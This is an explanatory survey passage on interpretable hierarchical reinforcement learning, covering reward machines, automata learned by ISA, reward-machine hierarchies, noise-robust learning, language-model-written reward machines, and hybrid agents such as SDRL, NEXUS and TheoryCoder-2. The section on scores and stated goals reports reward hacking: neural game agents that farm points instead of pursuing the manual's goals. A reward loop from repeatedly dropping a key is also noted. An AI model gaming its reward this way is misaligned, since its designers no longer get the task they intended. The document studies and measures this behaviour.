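Some tasks require an agent to reach subgoals in a particular order, such as fetching coffee before going to an office. A map of positions can show where the doorways are but not this order, because it doesn't record what the agent has already done. Another group of methods records the order in a finite-state machine, which is always in exactly one of a small number of states and moves to another when a particular event occurs. A person can draw the machine as a diagram, with circles for the states and arrows (called edges) for the events.

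### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a finite-state machine to give the agent its rewards. In its simple form, a reward machine has states, including a start state, and edges between them. Each edge carries a condition on events and a reward. A separate program, the labelling function, checks after every step which events have just occurred.

Their main example is an office building on a 12 by 9 grid. The agent picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee machine, delivers it by stepping on the office, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The reward machine for "fetch coffee, then deliver it" has two working states and two ways to end:

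| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Decoration | End (failure) | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | End (success) | 1 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End (failure) | 0 |

In every other case, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward.

Suppose the agent is in a corridor with the coffee machine at one end and the office at the other. To choose which way to go, it needs to know both its position and the state of the finite-state machine. The grid has 108 cells and the finite-state machine has two working states, so a Q-table with a row for each combination has 216 rows. Ordinary Q-learning works with this table because the reward no longer depends on anything missing from it.

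A machine for the item-picking task with three item types would have the states "nothing yet", "type 1 taken" and "type 2 taken", which serve the same purpose as the invented predicates HasType1 and HasType2. A machine can also have an edge back to an earlier state, for example when a thief takes the type 2 item. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent cannot represent such a transition. But a machine needs a separate state for every combination of achievements whose order doesn't matter. Three keys that the agent can collect in any order require eight states before the door opens, but only three predicates. A finite machine also can't keep an unlimited count, such as the number of times the agent has visited a cell.

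### Turning edges into subtasks

*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of learning to act with such a machine. In the first, the agent learns a separate skill for each edge, such as "reach the office", and a policy for choosing among the edges that leave the current state. For each skill, the agent receives a separate reward when the condition on that edge becomes true. It can therefore learn the way to the office before it has ever delivered a coffee, and it can reuse the skill wherever the same condition appears.

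In the second, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced as Q-learning for reward machines, the agent learns one policy for each machine state and trains every policy to obtain the final reward. One step of experience updates all of them. For example, an agent that walks into the office empty-handed also learns what reward the same step would have earned if it had been carrying coffee.

The first method can learn a worse route. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 20 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 6 from the office. A skill that only has to reach coffee will go to the nearer machine, making the trip 23 steps instead of 11. With a Q-table, the second method eventually finds the best route. However, the first usually learned faster in the experiments, because it didn't have to complete the whole task before any reward could spread backwards.

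### How ISA finds the machine

In both methods so far, a person could write the machine by hand. ISA, short for Induction of Subgoal Automata, learns it while the agent is learning to act. A subgoal automaton is a reward machine with one success state, one failure state and no rewards written on its edges. The search for it uses inductive logic programming, a technique that looks for logical rules to account for a set of examples, and works as follows:

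1. ISA starts with a start state, a success state and a failure state, with no edges between them.
2. The agent acts, and ISA records the events of each attempt in order. This record, or trace, is a goal trace if the attempt succeeded, a dead-end trace if it failed for good, and an incomplete trace if it did neither.
3. After every step, ISA compares the machine's state with what actually happened. A trace is a counterexample if, for instance, the agent has reached the goal but the machine is not in its success state.
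4. ISA adds the counterexample to its collection. A logic programming system called ILASP then searches for a machine that classifies every trace in the collection correctly.
5. If no machine of the current size fits, ISA adds a state and searches again. The first machine it finds therefore has the fewest states possible under the limits on its edges.
6. The agent continues with the new machine until the next counterexample.

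ISA doesn't run the first search until the agent has reached the goal once, so it depends on early luck just as Demin and Ponomaryov's agent does.

In the coffee task, suppose the first goal trace is "coffee, office". The smallest machine that fits has a single edge from start to success, and its condition could be "office". The agent later enters the office without coffee and the task doesn't end, so ISA adds the incomplete trace "office". The condition "coffee" still fits both traces, but the next time the agent picks up coffee, the task doesn't end, so ISA adds the incomplete trace "coffee". No single edge fits all three traces, so ISA adds a state between start and success. The new machine requires coffee first and the office second.

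The finished machine also has an edge for grids where the coffee and the office share a cell, and edges to the failure state for broken decorations. Finding it took an average of 8.7 traces and 0.4 seconds of searching. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that the number of relearning steps is finite if a correct machine exists within the limits of the search.

### Where the smallest machine is too simple

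Preferring small state machines can cause the learner to omit a subgoal. If the only route to the office passes the coffee machine, the agent never enters the office without coffee, so the learned state machine can treat reaching the office as sufficient. It will then be wrong in buildings where the agent can reach the office without coffee. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues reduce this risk by training on 50 randomly generated office grids at once.

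More variety doesn't help if one of the events can occur only after the others, as in the item-picking task. The goal there is Center(type3), PickedUp, and those readings never occur together until the agent has collected the earlier items. If ISA had both readings in its vocabulary, a machine with one edge would fit every trace, and ISA would find no subgoals. If the vocabulary instead contained only the type of item the agent was standing on, some visits to a type 3 item would succeed and others would not, so ISA would need the full chain. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent avoids this problem because it learns what makes an action succeed, whereas ISA learns only how to recognise a success.

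### How far ISA scales

The table shows average results over 20 runs, leaving out runs in which a search exceeded its two-hour limit. The first two tasks take place in the office. The others are in CraftWorld, a 39 by 39 grid with raw materials and workstations.

| Task | Events required | Machine states | Total search time | Traces needed | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | Coffee, office | 4 | 0.4 seconds | 9 | 0 |
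| Visit ABCD | A, B, C, D | 6 | 2.7 minutes | 55 | 0 |
| Make plank | Wood, toolshed | 3 | 0.2 seconds | 4 | 0 |
| Get gold | Iron and wood in either order, factory, bridge | 6 | 1 minute | 31 | 0 |
| Make axe | Wood, workbench, toolshed, with iron at any time before the toolshed | 7 | 50 minutes | 47 | 4 |
| Get gem | As for the axe, then the axe itself | 8 | 103 minutes | 117 | 9 |

When the search finished in time, agents with learned machines performed about as well as agents with handwritten ones. But adding two states to a six-state machine raised the search time from about a minute to well over an hour, and nearly half the runs failed. The door with three keys would need nine states, counting the success state, so ISA might run out of time. ISA wouldn't reject the keys one at a time as Demin and Ponomaryov's test does, because it checks a whole machine against all the traces.

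These times also depend on several restrictions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ruled out machines with loops, which excludes the backward edge for a stolen item. They allowed only one edge from any state to another and shortened the traces before the search.

ISA also worked in a box of moving coloured balls, where the agent has to touch the colours in a given order. Positions are continuous, but touching a red ball is a discrete event, and ISA found the machine for "red, green, blue" in 3.7 seconds. Neural networks chose the movements, so a person could read the order of the subgoals but not how the agent reached each one.

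### Machines that call other machines

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, make larger tasks manageable by letting an edge in one machine call another machine. For example, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and one for leather, in either order, and then waits for a final event. The book machine pauses while the paper machine runs, and a list of unfinished calls records where to resume, as in an ordinary computer program. No machine may call itself, even indirectly.

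Any such hierarchy can be flattened into a single machine that accepts and rejects the same traces, but the flat machine can be exponentially larger. Suppose the lowest machine waits for two events, and each machine above it calls the one below twice. Each machine has three states, so ten levels need 30 states. The flat machine has to track 1,024 events in a row, which takes 1,025 states.

The agent learns the hierarchy through a curriculum, a sequence of tasks from easy to hard. A person assigns each task a level, and the agent starts with level 1, where the machines call no others. It practises most on the tasks it does worst. Once its average return on every task up to the current level passes a threshold, the agent can start the next level, where machines can call any it has already learned. The search for each machine resembles ISA's, except that it begins from the shortest of several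 goal traces. Searches that began from a single goal trace timed out in every version of CraftWorld.

The lower-level skills also help the agent explore. It chooses random skills and runs each to its end, instead of choosing random moves. The benefit was greatest for a milk bucket task in a four-room grid with lava, where exploring with random moves took 128 times as many episodes to collect the goal traces.

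The experiments covered 13 CraftWorld tasks at four levels, the highest of which was making a cake. Learning all the machines took between 17 and 27 minutes of search time, depending on the grid. For comparison, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tried to learn flat machines for some of the same tasks:

- **Milk bucket (level 2):** The hierarchy took 1.5 seconds. The same learner took 3.2 seconds to find a flat machine, and three other learners took between 17 and 348 seconds.
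- **Book, book and quill, and cake (levels 2 to 4):** The hierarchies took a few minutes at most. None of the learners could find a useful flat machine in the two hours allowed.
- **Two longer tasks with coloured balls:** The hierarchies took a few seconds, while the flat learners timed out.

The hierarchical learner had an advantage because it could call machines from earlier tasks. This reuse is the purpose of the method, but the curriculum had already supplied part of the solution, since someone had decided that the learner should learn to make a bucket before a milk bucket. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent gets no such curriculum and determines the number of levels itself, though it has done so only for two subgoals in a fixed order.

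Reusing machines does not always make the search easier, because each machine the agent has learned is another possible label for every edge. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues allowed calls only to the machines a task needed, learning in CraftWorld was five to seven times faster.

The comparison also shows that a finite-state machine can be hard to read. For the milk bucket, the smallest flat machine had 4 states and 3 edges. DeepSynth, which searches for a machine that predicts the next event well, produced machines with about 13 states and 93 edges for the same task. These machines encoded accidental patterns in the agent's exploration as well as the task.

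### The vocabulary of events

These learners work out the order of events, but a person has to list the events, write the program that detects them, and signal success and failure. For a hierarchy, the person also has to supply the tasks and their levels. Choosing which events to list is a substantial part of solving the problem. An agent told that coffee, mail, decorations and offices are worth noticing has only a few possible subgoals to consider, even though the building has 108 cells.

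If the list leaves out a necessary event, successful and failed attempts can produce identical traces. Without an event for coffee, for example, some attempts that contain only "office" succeed and others fail. No machine can classify identical traces in two different ways, so ISA would keep adding states until it ran out of time. The result could be worse if the traces happen to differ in some irrelevant event. ISA might then find a machine that requires a visit to location A before the office, and a reader would have no obvious reason to doubt it. Unnecessary events do less damage, but they slow the search.

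Detection errors cause similar problems. If the detector misses the coffee once, a successful attempt looks like a delivery without coffee, and ISA treats every trace as certain. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) note that most methods for learning reward machines assume perfect detection, and that errors lead to incorrect machines.

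When an event is rare, most of the positive responses from even a fairly good detector can be false. Suppose a coffee detector responds in 90% of cells with coffee and 5% of cells without it, and 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. If the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, then by Bayes' rule, the probability that coffee is present when the detector responds is only about 25%.

Parac and colleagues' method, Prob-IRM, stores these probabilities instead of yes-or-no events. It penalizes misclassifying each trace, with smaller penalties for more doubtful traces, and searches for the machine with the lowest total of rule length and penalties. If a doubtful trace has a penalty of 3 and accounting for it would lengthen the rules by 5, the search ignores the trace. The agent also keeps a probability for each machine state because it is uncertain which events have occurred.

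In discrete and continuous environments with varying levels of noise, Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a neural network with memory. The machine is as easy to read as before, but a person following the agent's progress now sees probabilities, such as "80% has coffee, 20% no coffee," instead of a single current state.

A more ambitious aim is to learn the events too. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) tries to recover both the machine and the labelling function from records of the states visited. Events found this way would have no names, so a person would still need to work out what each one meant.

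### Machines written by foundation models

Foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad collections of text and often images, can supply the missing vocabulary. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), such a model receives a written task and a picture of the environment. It writes the reward machine, along with Python code that detects each event and a plain-English instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". A second model critiques the result and the first revises it over several rounds, and a person can replace the second model in any round.

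A reinforcement-learning agent then trains with the machine's rewards. Its neural network also receives the current instruction as a list of numbers, with similar lists for instructions that have similar meanings. What the agent learns about fetching a blue key can therefore help it fetch a red one. In one demonstration, an agent solved a new combination of familiar subtasks without further training.

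Creus Castanyer and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds with keys and locked doors, among other environments. On three of the harder grid tasks, their agent earned nearly the maximum reward, while the agents they compared it with, including one with a curiosity bonus and a language model that chose actions directly, made no progress. In a three-dimensional world modelled on Minecraft, their agent learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. The same learning algorithm without the finite-state machine made almost no progress. Each result is an average of only three runs, but the differences were large.

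Creus Castanyer and colleagues list seven tasks or groups of tasks, and people had to correct the machines in three of them. One machine had no edge for dropping a key after picking it up. Another gave rewards too rarely until a person suggested counting doors crossed or rooms entered. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the rewards led the arm to grasp an object but not move it, so a person rescaled the rewards.

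The dropped key shows why rewards on backward edges need care. Picking up the key earned 0.1. Without a penalty for dropping it, the agent could have collected rewards forever by picking it up and dropping it again. The corrected machine subtracts 0.1 for a drop, so the loop gives no net reward.

The foundation model for most of these tasks was GPT-4o, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones. In a separate test on 1,000 tasks, with another language model as the judge, larger models wrote correct machines and detectors more reliably, so newer models should need less correction. One of the models in that test was better at writing valid machines than working detectors. A person checking the result therefore has to read the code as well as the diagram, because the code behind an edge labelled "has key" may test for something else.

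ARM-FM's subgoals are readable, but the agent doesn't discover them. The foundation model generates them from its prior knowledge of keys, doors and mining before the agent acts, and the agent learns only how to achieve each one. With ISA, the agent's successes and failures determine the order of the subgoals, although people choose the events. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent comes closest to full discovery because it also builds each subgoal's description from raw sensor readings, although people choose the sensors.

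The difference between ARM-FM and ISA matters most in an environment with unusual rules. If a door opened only after the agent had put its key down, a foundation model would probably still produce "get key, open door". ARM-FM revises its machines using feedback from another model or a person, not counterexamples from the agent's attempts. ISA checks its machine after every step, which could expose the mistake if putting down a key was on the list of events.

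## Readable plans carried out by neural skills

A reward machine can specify that an agent should get the key before opening the door, but an agent playing a video game must still work out which buttons to press, sometimes from images alone. In a hybrid agent, the upper level uses readable symbols to choose a subgoal, and a neural network at the lower level carries it out. A record of the agent's decisions might read "go to the lower right ladder, then to the lower left ladder", but the network's weights determine the dozens of button presses this takes.

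Saulières lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, 12 of which focus on interpretability, and classes them all as inherently understandable. In a hybrid, only the upper level is inherently understandable. What a reader can learn from that level depends on who supplied its symbols and whether the networks' behavior matches them.

### A planner that grades its skills

*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) presents a hybrid system for the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down to a key, worth 100 points, and carry it back up to a door, worth 300. This takes more than 200 button presses, and an ordinary deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network, often scores zero.

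Lyu and colleagues supplied all the symbols. They named six locations, including the middle platform, the two lower ladders and the right door. They also wrote rules for moving between locations and using the key, and software that recognises the player's location on the screen. This gave 13 possible subtasks, such as "middle platform to right door, with key". The agent then repeats a loop:

1. A planner searches for a sequence of subtasks with a higher estimated value than the previous plan. Untried subtasks start with very high values, so the planner is drawn to them.
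2. For each subtask in the plan, a neural network practises on screen images and earns a reward for reaching the subtask's end state.
3. A third component, the meta-controller, checks how often each skill succeeded in its last 100 episodes. Below 90%, the subtask receives a large penalty. Otherwise, its value reflects the reward the agent obtained from the game.
4. The planner uses the new values to look for a better plan, and the loop ends when it can't find one.

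Lyu and colleagues prove that if the value estimates converge, the loop ends with the best plan. The proof covers only plans that the handwritten rules allow, so a location missing from those rules could still rule out a better route.

The agent reached the maximum score of 400 after about 1.5 million steps of experience. A hierarchical deep Q-network, which has no symbolic planner, could not do so reliably after about 2.5 million. The final plan has seven subtasks and is easy to follow. The agent goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder and the key, then returns the same way and continues to the door.

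The agent discovered which subtasks it could learn and which to put in the plan, but not the subtasks themselves. It learned ten of the 13 and discarded the other three as too difficult. One skill, for reaching a spot beside a rotating skull, reached a 90% success rate and then fell to zero because its network was unstable. The meta-controller's check matters because the subtask's description, "go to the left of the skull", did not change when the skill failed. The 90% threshold does not guarantee a good plan, since seven independent skills that each succeed 90% of the time would all succeed in only 48% of attempts. In the experiments, the seven skills in the final plan reached 100%.

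The planner's only goal is to find a plan with a higher value than the last one. Lyu and colleagues tested this goal in a small taxi world without neural networks. Collecting a coupon earned 10 points, and delivering a passenger earned 50 in the first task and 5 less in each new task. From the eighth task on, when a delivery earned 15 or less, the best policy was to collect the coupon and ignore the passenger. Their agent switched to this policy, while an earlier system with the fixed goal of delivering the passenger did not. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent also has a fixed goal, so it could not make this kind of change.

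### Learning the rules of the upper level

SDRL needs a person to write down what each subtask requires and changes. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021), the agent instead learns these rules with inductive logic programming, the technique that ISA uses to find its state machines.

Their main test was a 17 by 17 grid of 16 small rooms with coloured keys and locks. The robot could see only its current room and had to open several locks to reach the target. It learned four rules:

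- The robot can reach room Y from room X if an open corridor connects them.
- It can also reach room Y if the lock between the rooms has colour C and the robot has the key of that colour.
- Reaching a room means the robot has visited it.
- Reaching a room that contains a key of colour C gives the robot that key.

The program starts with a very general rule that the robot reaches whichever room it heads for. When the robot fails at a locked corridor, the program makes the rule more specific by adding a condition or replacing a variable. When the robot succeeds in a way that no rule predicts, the program adds new rules. It then adjusts a numerical weight for each rule to find the rules that best explain the record. Because the rules use variables, they also apply to new rooms and colours.

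The upper level alternates between practicing with the real robot and in the learned model. This made it about 40% more data-efficient than a hierarchical deep Q-network and 30% more than SDRL. For this comparison, Xu and Fekri removed SDRL's handwritten description of how subtasks change the world, so the result doesn't apply to SDRL with a good expert description. The learned rules also sped up learning on two new maps. On the harder one, which had a lock leading to a dead end, the agent succeeded within 100 episodes, while the hierarchical deep Q-network still had not after 200.

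Xu and Fekri supplied the predicates and the list of subgoals, and the agent received the truth value of each predicate from the environment, including predicates that record the past. In a second test, a robot had to visit a red circle before a yellow one, and it learned a rule that requires visitedRed. The robot only had to learn which of four supplied predicates about the past mattered, whereas Demin and Ponomaryov's agent had to invent its equivalent of visitedRed, HasType1.

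The learned rules are short enough to check for omissions. The robot in the grid can hold only one key at a time, but none of the published rules covers losing a key. Under these rules, the robot could collect both keys before opening either lock.

### Creating skills from observed changes

*Creativity of AI*, by Jin, Ma and colleagues, describes an agent called SORL that also creates its own list of subtasks. People still supply the propositions, such as "at the middle ladder" and "the key exists", and a function that determines from the screen which are true.

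The agent begins with one skill, which presses buttons at random until a proposition changes. It records each new change as an action model, a description of what was true beforehand and what changed. If no existing skill produces that change, the agent creates a new skill and trains a neural network for it. A planner then combines the action models into plans, each earning more reward than the last. The agent names its action models act0, act1 and so on, and people add descriptions such as "pick up the key".

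One skill can serve several action models. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can walk from the middle ladder to the right door with or without the key, but only the trip with the key opens the door. SDRL and the hierarchical deep Q-network train a separate skill for each trip, while SORL reuses one skill with only a little more training. In a longer paper, Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021) report that SORL learned 11 action models and seven skills for this room and reached the maximum score in 0.7 million steps. The other two methods needed more than 1.5 million.

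SORL's descriptions do not separate relevant conditions from irrelevant ones, because each precondition records whether every proposition was true or false at the time. This does little harm with four locations and a key. If the designers added a proposition for whether a lamp was on, and the lamp was sometimes on, the agent could need twice as many action models to describe the same moves. Demin and Ponomaryov's definition of a law would exclude the lamp.

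Other methods rely less on symbols given in advance. In *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* (Sartor, Oddi and colleagues, 2022), an agent explores a treasure-hunting game and discovers skills before it has a planning model. The method then derives a probabilistic symbolic model from those skills, and the agent uses it to plan for goals that people set. In *Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, 2025), an agent invents skills with symbolic descriptions over a series of problems and reuses them in new ones.

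### NEXUS

*Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) presents NEXUS, a hybrid that has no planner. At every step, NEXUS uses a few rules to choose a skill based on the current situation. The agent receives a list of the game's objects and their properties, such as position, directly from the game software rather than working from images.

One of the test games is Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and must surface for oxygen. NEXUS has three skills for this game, and its rules are:

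1. If oxygen is low or the submarine has a full load of divers, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue it.
4. Otherwise, fight.

The rules need no memory because the game state includes the number of divers on board.

Each skill is a neural network with its own reward. The rescue skill earns a reward when the number of divers on board rises, and the surfacing skill earns one when the oxygen refills. The fighting skill gains 1 when the game score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life. All three networks learn from every step, whichever is in control, much as in Q-learning for reward machines.

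Emunds and colleagues compare three versions of the upper level:

- The symbolic version follows the four rules above, so exactly one rule accounts for each choice.
- The neural version has no rules. A network learns which skill brings the highest game score.
- The neuro-symbolic version uses rules to decide which skills are allowed, and a network chooses among them. In Seaquest, fighting is always allowed, rescuing is allowed if a diver is available, and surfacing is allowed if oxygen is low or the load is full.

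A language model, GPT-4o, generated the skills, rewards and rules for choosing between skills from the game's manual and a description of the state, so the agent doesn't discover its subgoals through experience. People then revised much of this output. For Seaquest, they dropped a fourth skill for avoiding obstacles, rewrote all three rewards, set the thresholds for "low" oxygen and "close" enemies, and changed the order of the rules. For Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft, they wrote the skill rewards themselves. They also derived the neuro-symbolic rules by hand. Emunds and colleagues suggest automating some of the checks by revising the output based on the agent's performance, as the SCALAR method does.

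### Shorter rules and what they leave out

NUDGE, an earlier method, uses rules to choose single actions. One of its rules for Seaquest makes the submarine fire if it is facing left and a visible enemy is to its left at the same depth. The table compares NUDGE's policy with the two rule-based versions of NEXUS.

| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Predicates in the rules | Average checks per decision |
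|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The averages for NUDGE and the symbolic version weight every outcome equally, regardless of how often each occurs in play. For NUDGE, Emunds and colleagues assume that a reader goes down the list until a rule applies. The first rule takes one check and the last takes 46, with a mean of 23.56 checks across all 16 rules.

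The figures for NEXUS exclude its neural networks. A person who has worked through NUDGE's rules knows which way the submarine will move or whether it will fire, but after three checks of the NEXUS rules, the person knows only that it will fight. The comparison therefore measures how much easier a less detailed account is to follow. Emunds and colleagues did not test whether people understand the agent better.

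The neuro-symbolic version's 2.5 checks don't fully explain its choice of skill, because a network chooses among the skills the rules allow. In Seaquest, this version used the rescue skill in about 20% of all steps, and in 30% of the steps where the rules allowed it. The rules must therefore have allowed rescuing in about two-thirds of all steps. Since fighting is always allowed, the network had more than one skill to choose from in at least those steps. Performance fell when Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choices with random choices among the allowed skills, which shows that its choices mattered.

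### Scores, stated goals and easier games

An agent can earn a high score without pursuing the game's intended goal, a problem known as reward hacking. In Seaquest, ordinary neural agents mostly shoot enemies instead of rescuing the divers. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo must climb to her child, they stay near the bottom and punch monkeys or catch falling apples. Emunds and colleagues therefore measured progress towards the goals stated in the game manuals as well as the score. They also tested the trained agents, without further training, in easier versions of the games with all threats removed.

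Each table cell gives the result in the standard game, then the result in the easier one. PQN is an ordinary neural agent that uses the learning algorithm NEXUS is based on. BlendRL combines rules for single actions with a neural policy.

| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo level completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 / 0 | 4.8 / 4.0 | 47.3% / 40.5% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 / 0 | 9.2 / 6.7 | 70.6% / 58.9% |
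| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 / 9,417 | 12.4 / 41.0 | 83.8% / 52.0% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 / 2,483 | 10.8 / 15.3 | 85.6% / 72.1% |
| NUDGE | 47 / 113 | 4.1 / 7.3 | 110.0% / 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 / 24,756 | 15.8 / 55.6 | 101.7% / 118.3% |

All three versions of NEXUS did better than PQN on the goals in the manuals. In Kangaroo, this did not always lead to a higher score. PQN scored 950 points, the symbolic version 1,030 and the neuro-symbolic version 909. Some of the differences are uncertain because results varied widely across the six runs.

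Part of the improvement must come from information in the manual, which PQN never received. Separate networks also seem to matter. Emunds and colleagues trained PQN as a single network with the skill rewards in three ways, one of which used the symbolic rules to decide which reward applied at each step. All three agents did much worse overall than NEXUS and tended to focus on one skill.

The benefit of readable rules is clearest in the easier version of Seaquest, which has no enemies. PQN and the neural version of NEXUS scored nothing there. The symbolic version collected more than three times as many divers as in the original game, because its rules still sent the submarine to rescue divers and to surface when necessary. In Crafter, Emunds and colleagues removed the need to drink, and all three versions did at least as well as before.

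Older rule-based methods outperformed NEXUS in some games. BlendRL collected more divers in both versions of Seaquest, although its results varied enormously, and both BlendRL and NUDGE completed more of Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the two methods' strong results in the easier games largely to extensive handwritten logic. NEXUS needs less handwritten logic and gives shorter explanations of its decisions, but it loses some performance and much of the explanatory detail.

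An agent that depends on a list of objects is also vulnerable to errors in detecting them. To simulate these errors, Emunds and colleagues made 10% of detections fail and added small random errors to the rest. In Seaquest, every agent did much worse when the errors appeared only after training, but the NEXUS agents lost little performance when the errors were also present during training. In Kangaroo, the errors did little harm and sometimes helped.

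### When a skill does not match its name

The symbolic version of NEXUS fully explains each choice of skill, with a reason such as "the submarine is surfacing because its oxygen is below 10". A person can also read the reward to see what the skill was trained to achieve. Neither explains how the skill's neural network steers the submarine, and the skill may not behave as its name suggests.

The fighting skill's reward, for example, increases whenever the score does, but the submarine can also score without fighting, as the results without enemies show. A network trained on this reward could learn to earn points some other way, and that behaviour would still appear in the record as "fight". GPT-4o had proposed a reward for reducing the number of enemies, which is closer to the skill's name, but people changed it. Conditions can be misleading too. In Xu and Fekri's test with coloured circles,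 "connected" means that the robot can get from one circle to the other in fewer than 300 steps, so it depends partly on how well the robot moves.

A skill can also achieve something other than its subgoal. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) studies agents that receive a list of subtasks and learn the best order. An agent heading for the office might pass the coffee machine and pick up a coffee that it needs for its reward. If the upper level learned only from the subtasks it had chosen, it would never learn the value of getting coffee. Han and colleagues therefore train the upper level on the subtask the agent actually completed. For the same reason, a record meant for human readers needs one column for the chosen subtask and another for what happened.

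Failures are harder to trace when they occur inside a skill. In Kangaroo, removing all the threats cut the symbolic version's progress from 83.8% of the level to 52.0%. The conditions for using the enemy-handling skill no longer applied, which left the skills for climbing and collecting fruit. The most likely explanation is that these skills' networks had come to depend on features of the standard game, but reading the rules cannot confirm this.

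Recording each skill's success rate would at least show when its name had become misleading. SDRL records these rates and drops skills that fail, whereas the symbolic version of NEXUS has fixed rules and would keep choosing a skill whose training had failed. But a success rate measures only whether the agent achieves the subgoal, not what it does on the way.

The division between levels also affects how a person can fix the agent's mistakes. If the submarine surfaces too late, they can raise the oxygen threshold in the rules. If it hits a shark on the way up, there is no rule to correct, so they would have to change the skill's reward or training and test whether the new network behaves better.

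## World models and subgoals written as programs by language models

Some newer agents replace a hybrid agent's neural networks with a lower level that people can read. A large language model writes their world model as source code, usually in Python, and the agents choose moves by running the code to predict what each move would do. A program can express more than a list of environment rules can. For example, "new position = old position + direction of travel" covers every cell of a grid, and a program can also count, measure distances and rotate shapes.

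### TheoryCoder-2

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, describe an agent called TheoryCoder-2 that has code at both levels. The language model GPT-4o writes three things for it:

- Abstract actions, each with preconditions and effects. In the handwritten version of "unlock", which the learned one resembles, the agent must hold a key that fits the door, and the effect is that the door is unlocked.
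- Predicate tests, which are short Python functions that check whether a statement such as "the door is unlocked" is true of the current state.
- A transition function, also in Python, which takes a state and a single move and returns the next state.

The agent combines them as follows:

1. The language model receives the first state of a level, a written description of the game and a few toy examples. It writes the abstract actions and the goal.
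2. The agent makes some random moves, and the language model writes a transition function that accounts for the results.
3. A classical planner, a program that works from preconditions and effects alone, puts the abstract actions in order. For a locked room, it might return "pick up the red key, unlock the red door".
4. For each abstract action, a search runs the transition function on every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on, until a predicate test shows that the effect has come about.
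5. The agent makes the moves. If the results differ from the predictions, the language model receives the errors and revises the transition function.

The agent's subgoals are the effects of its abstract actions. The language model draws them from its general knowledge and the game description, as language models do when they write reward machines. Prediction errors lead to changes in the transition function but not in the list of abstract actions. Ahmed and colleagues expect that in less familiar environments, the abstract actions will need trial and error as well.

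### The savings from reuse

The agent keeps its code and tries to reuse it on later levels. Ahmed and colleagues measured how many tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) this saved. They tested the agent on BabyAI, a set of grid worlds with keys and doors, and on MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack. WorldCoder, an earlier agent, also has a Python transition function but no abstract actions.

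| Level | TheoryCoder-2 | TheoryCoder-2 without reuse | WorldCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI, pick up a key | 8,588 | 8,588 | 18,013 |
| BabyAI, unlock a door | 33,116 | 33,116 | 97,938 |
| BabyAI, both skills, layout 1 | 1,961 | 44,725 | 119,330 |
| BabyAI, both skills, layout 2 | 2,528 | 45,175 | 120,200 |
| BabyAI, both skills, layout 3 | 2,454 | 45,017 | 120,375 |
| MiniHack, small room | 5,163 | 5,163 | 8,144 |
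| MiniHack, large room | 0 | 4,837 | 0 |
| MiniHack, traps | 0 | 5,007 | 0 |
| MiniHack, monster | 0 | 6,125 | 0 |
| MiniHack, Wand of Death | 19,433 | 19,433 | 62,165 |

In BabyAI, TheoryCoder-2's token use fell from about 33,000 to about 2,000 once it had code for picking up keys and unlocking doors. No agent solved the second of the three combined layouts, and only TheoryCoder-2 solved both of the others. On three MiniHack levels, its existing code worked without changes, so it used no tokens. WorldCoder also used none on those levels, which suggests that the saving there came from keeping the transition function and not from the abstract actions.

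Reusing a world model saves tokens only over a series of related levels. A language model that wrote out the moves directly, with no world model, needed 2,405 tokens to pick up the key and 5,705 to unlock the door, but about 41,000 on the first combined layout.

People supplied much of the knowledge in these programs. The description of BabyAI includes the rule that a locked door opens if the agent has the key of the same colour. The description of the Wand of Death level includes instructions to zap, select item f and then choose a direction, from about five squares away. The agent's "attack" action combines these instructions into a single step. Demin and Ponomaryov's agent is given no help of this kind.

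The predicate tests were sensitive to how the state represented doors. Ahmed and colleagues originally gave open and closed doors different names in the state, and the language model wrote tests that wrongly assumed an open door would disappear from the state. When they represented each door as one object marked as closed or not and locked or not, the tests were consistently correct. An agent with a faulty test can misjudge whether it has reached a subgoal even if its transition function is perfect.

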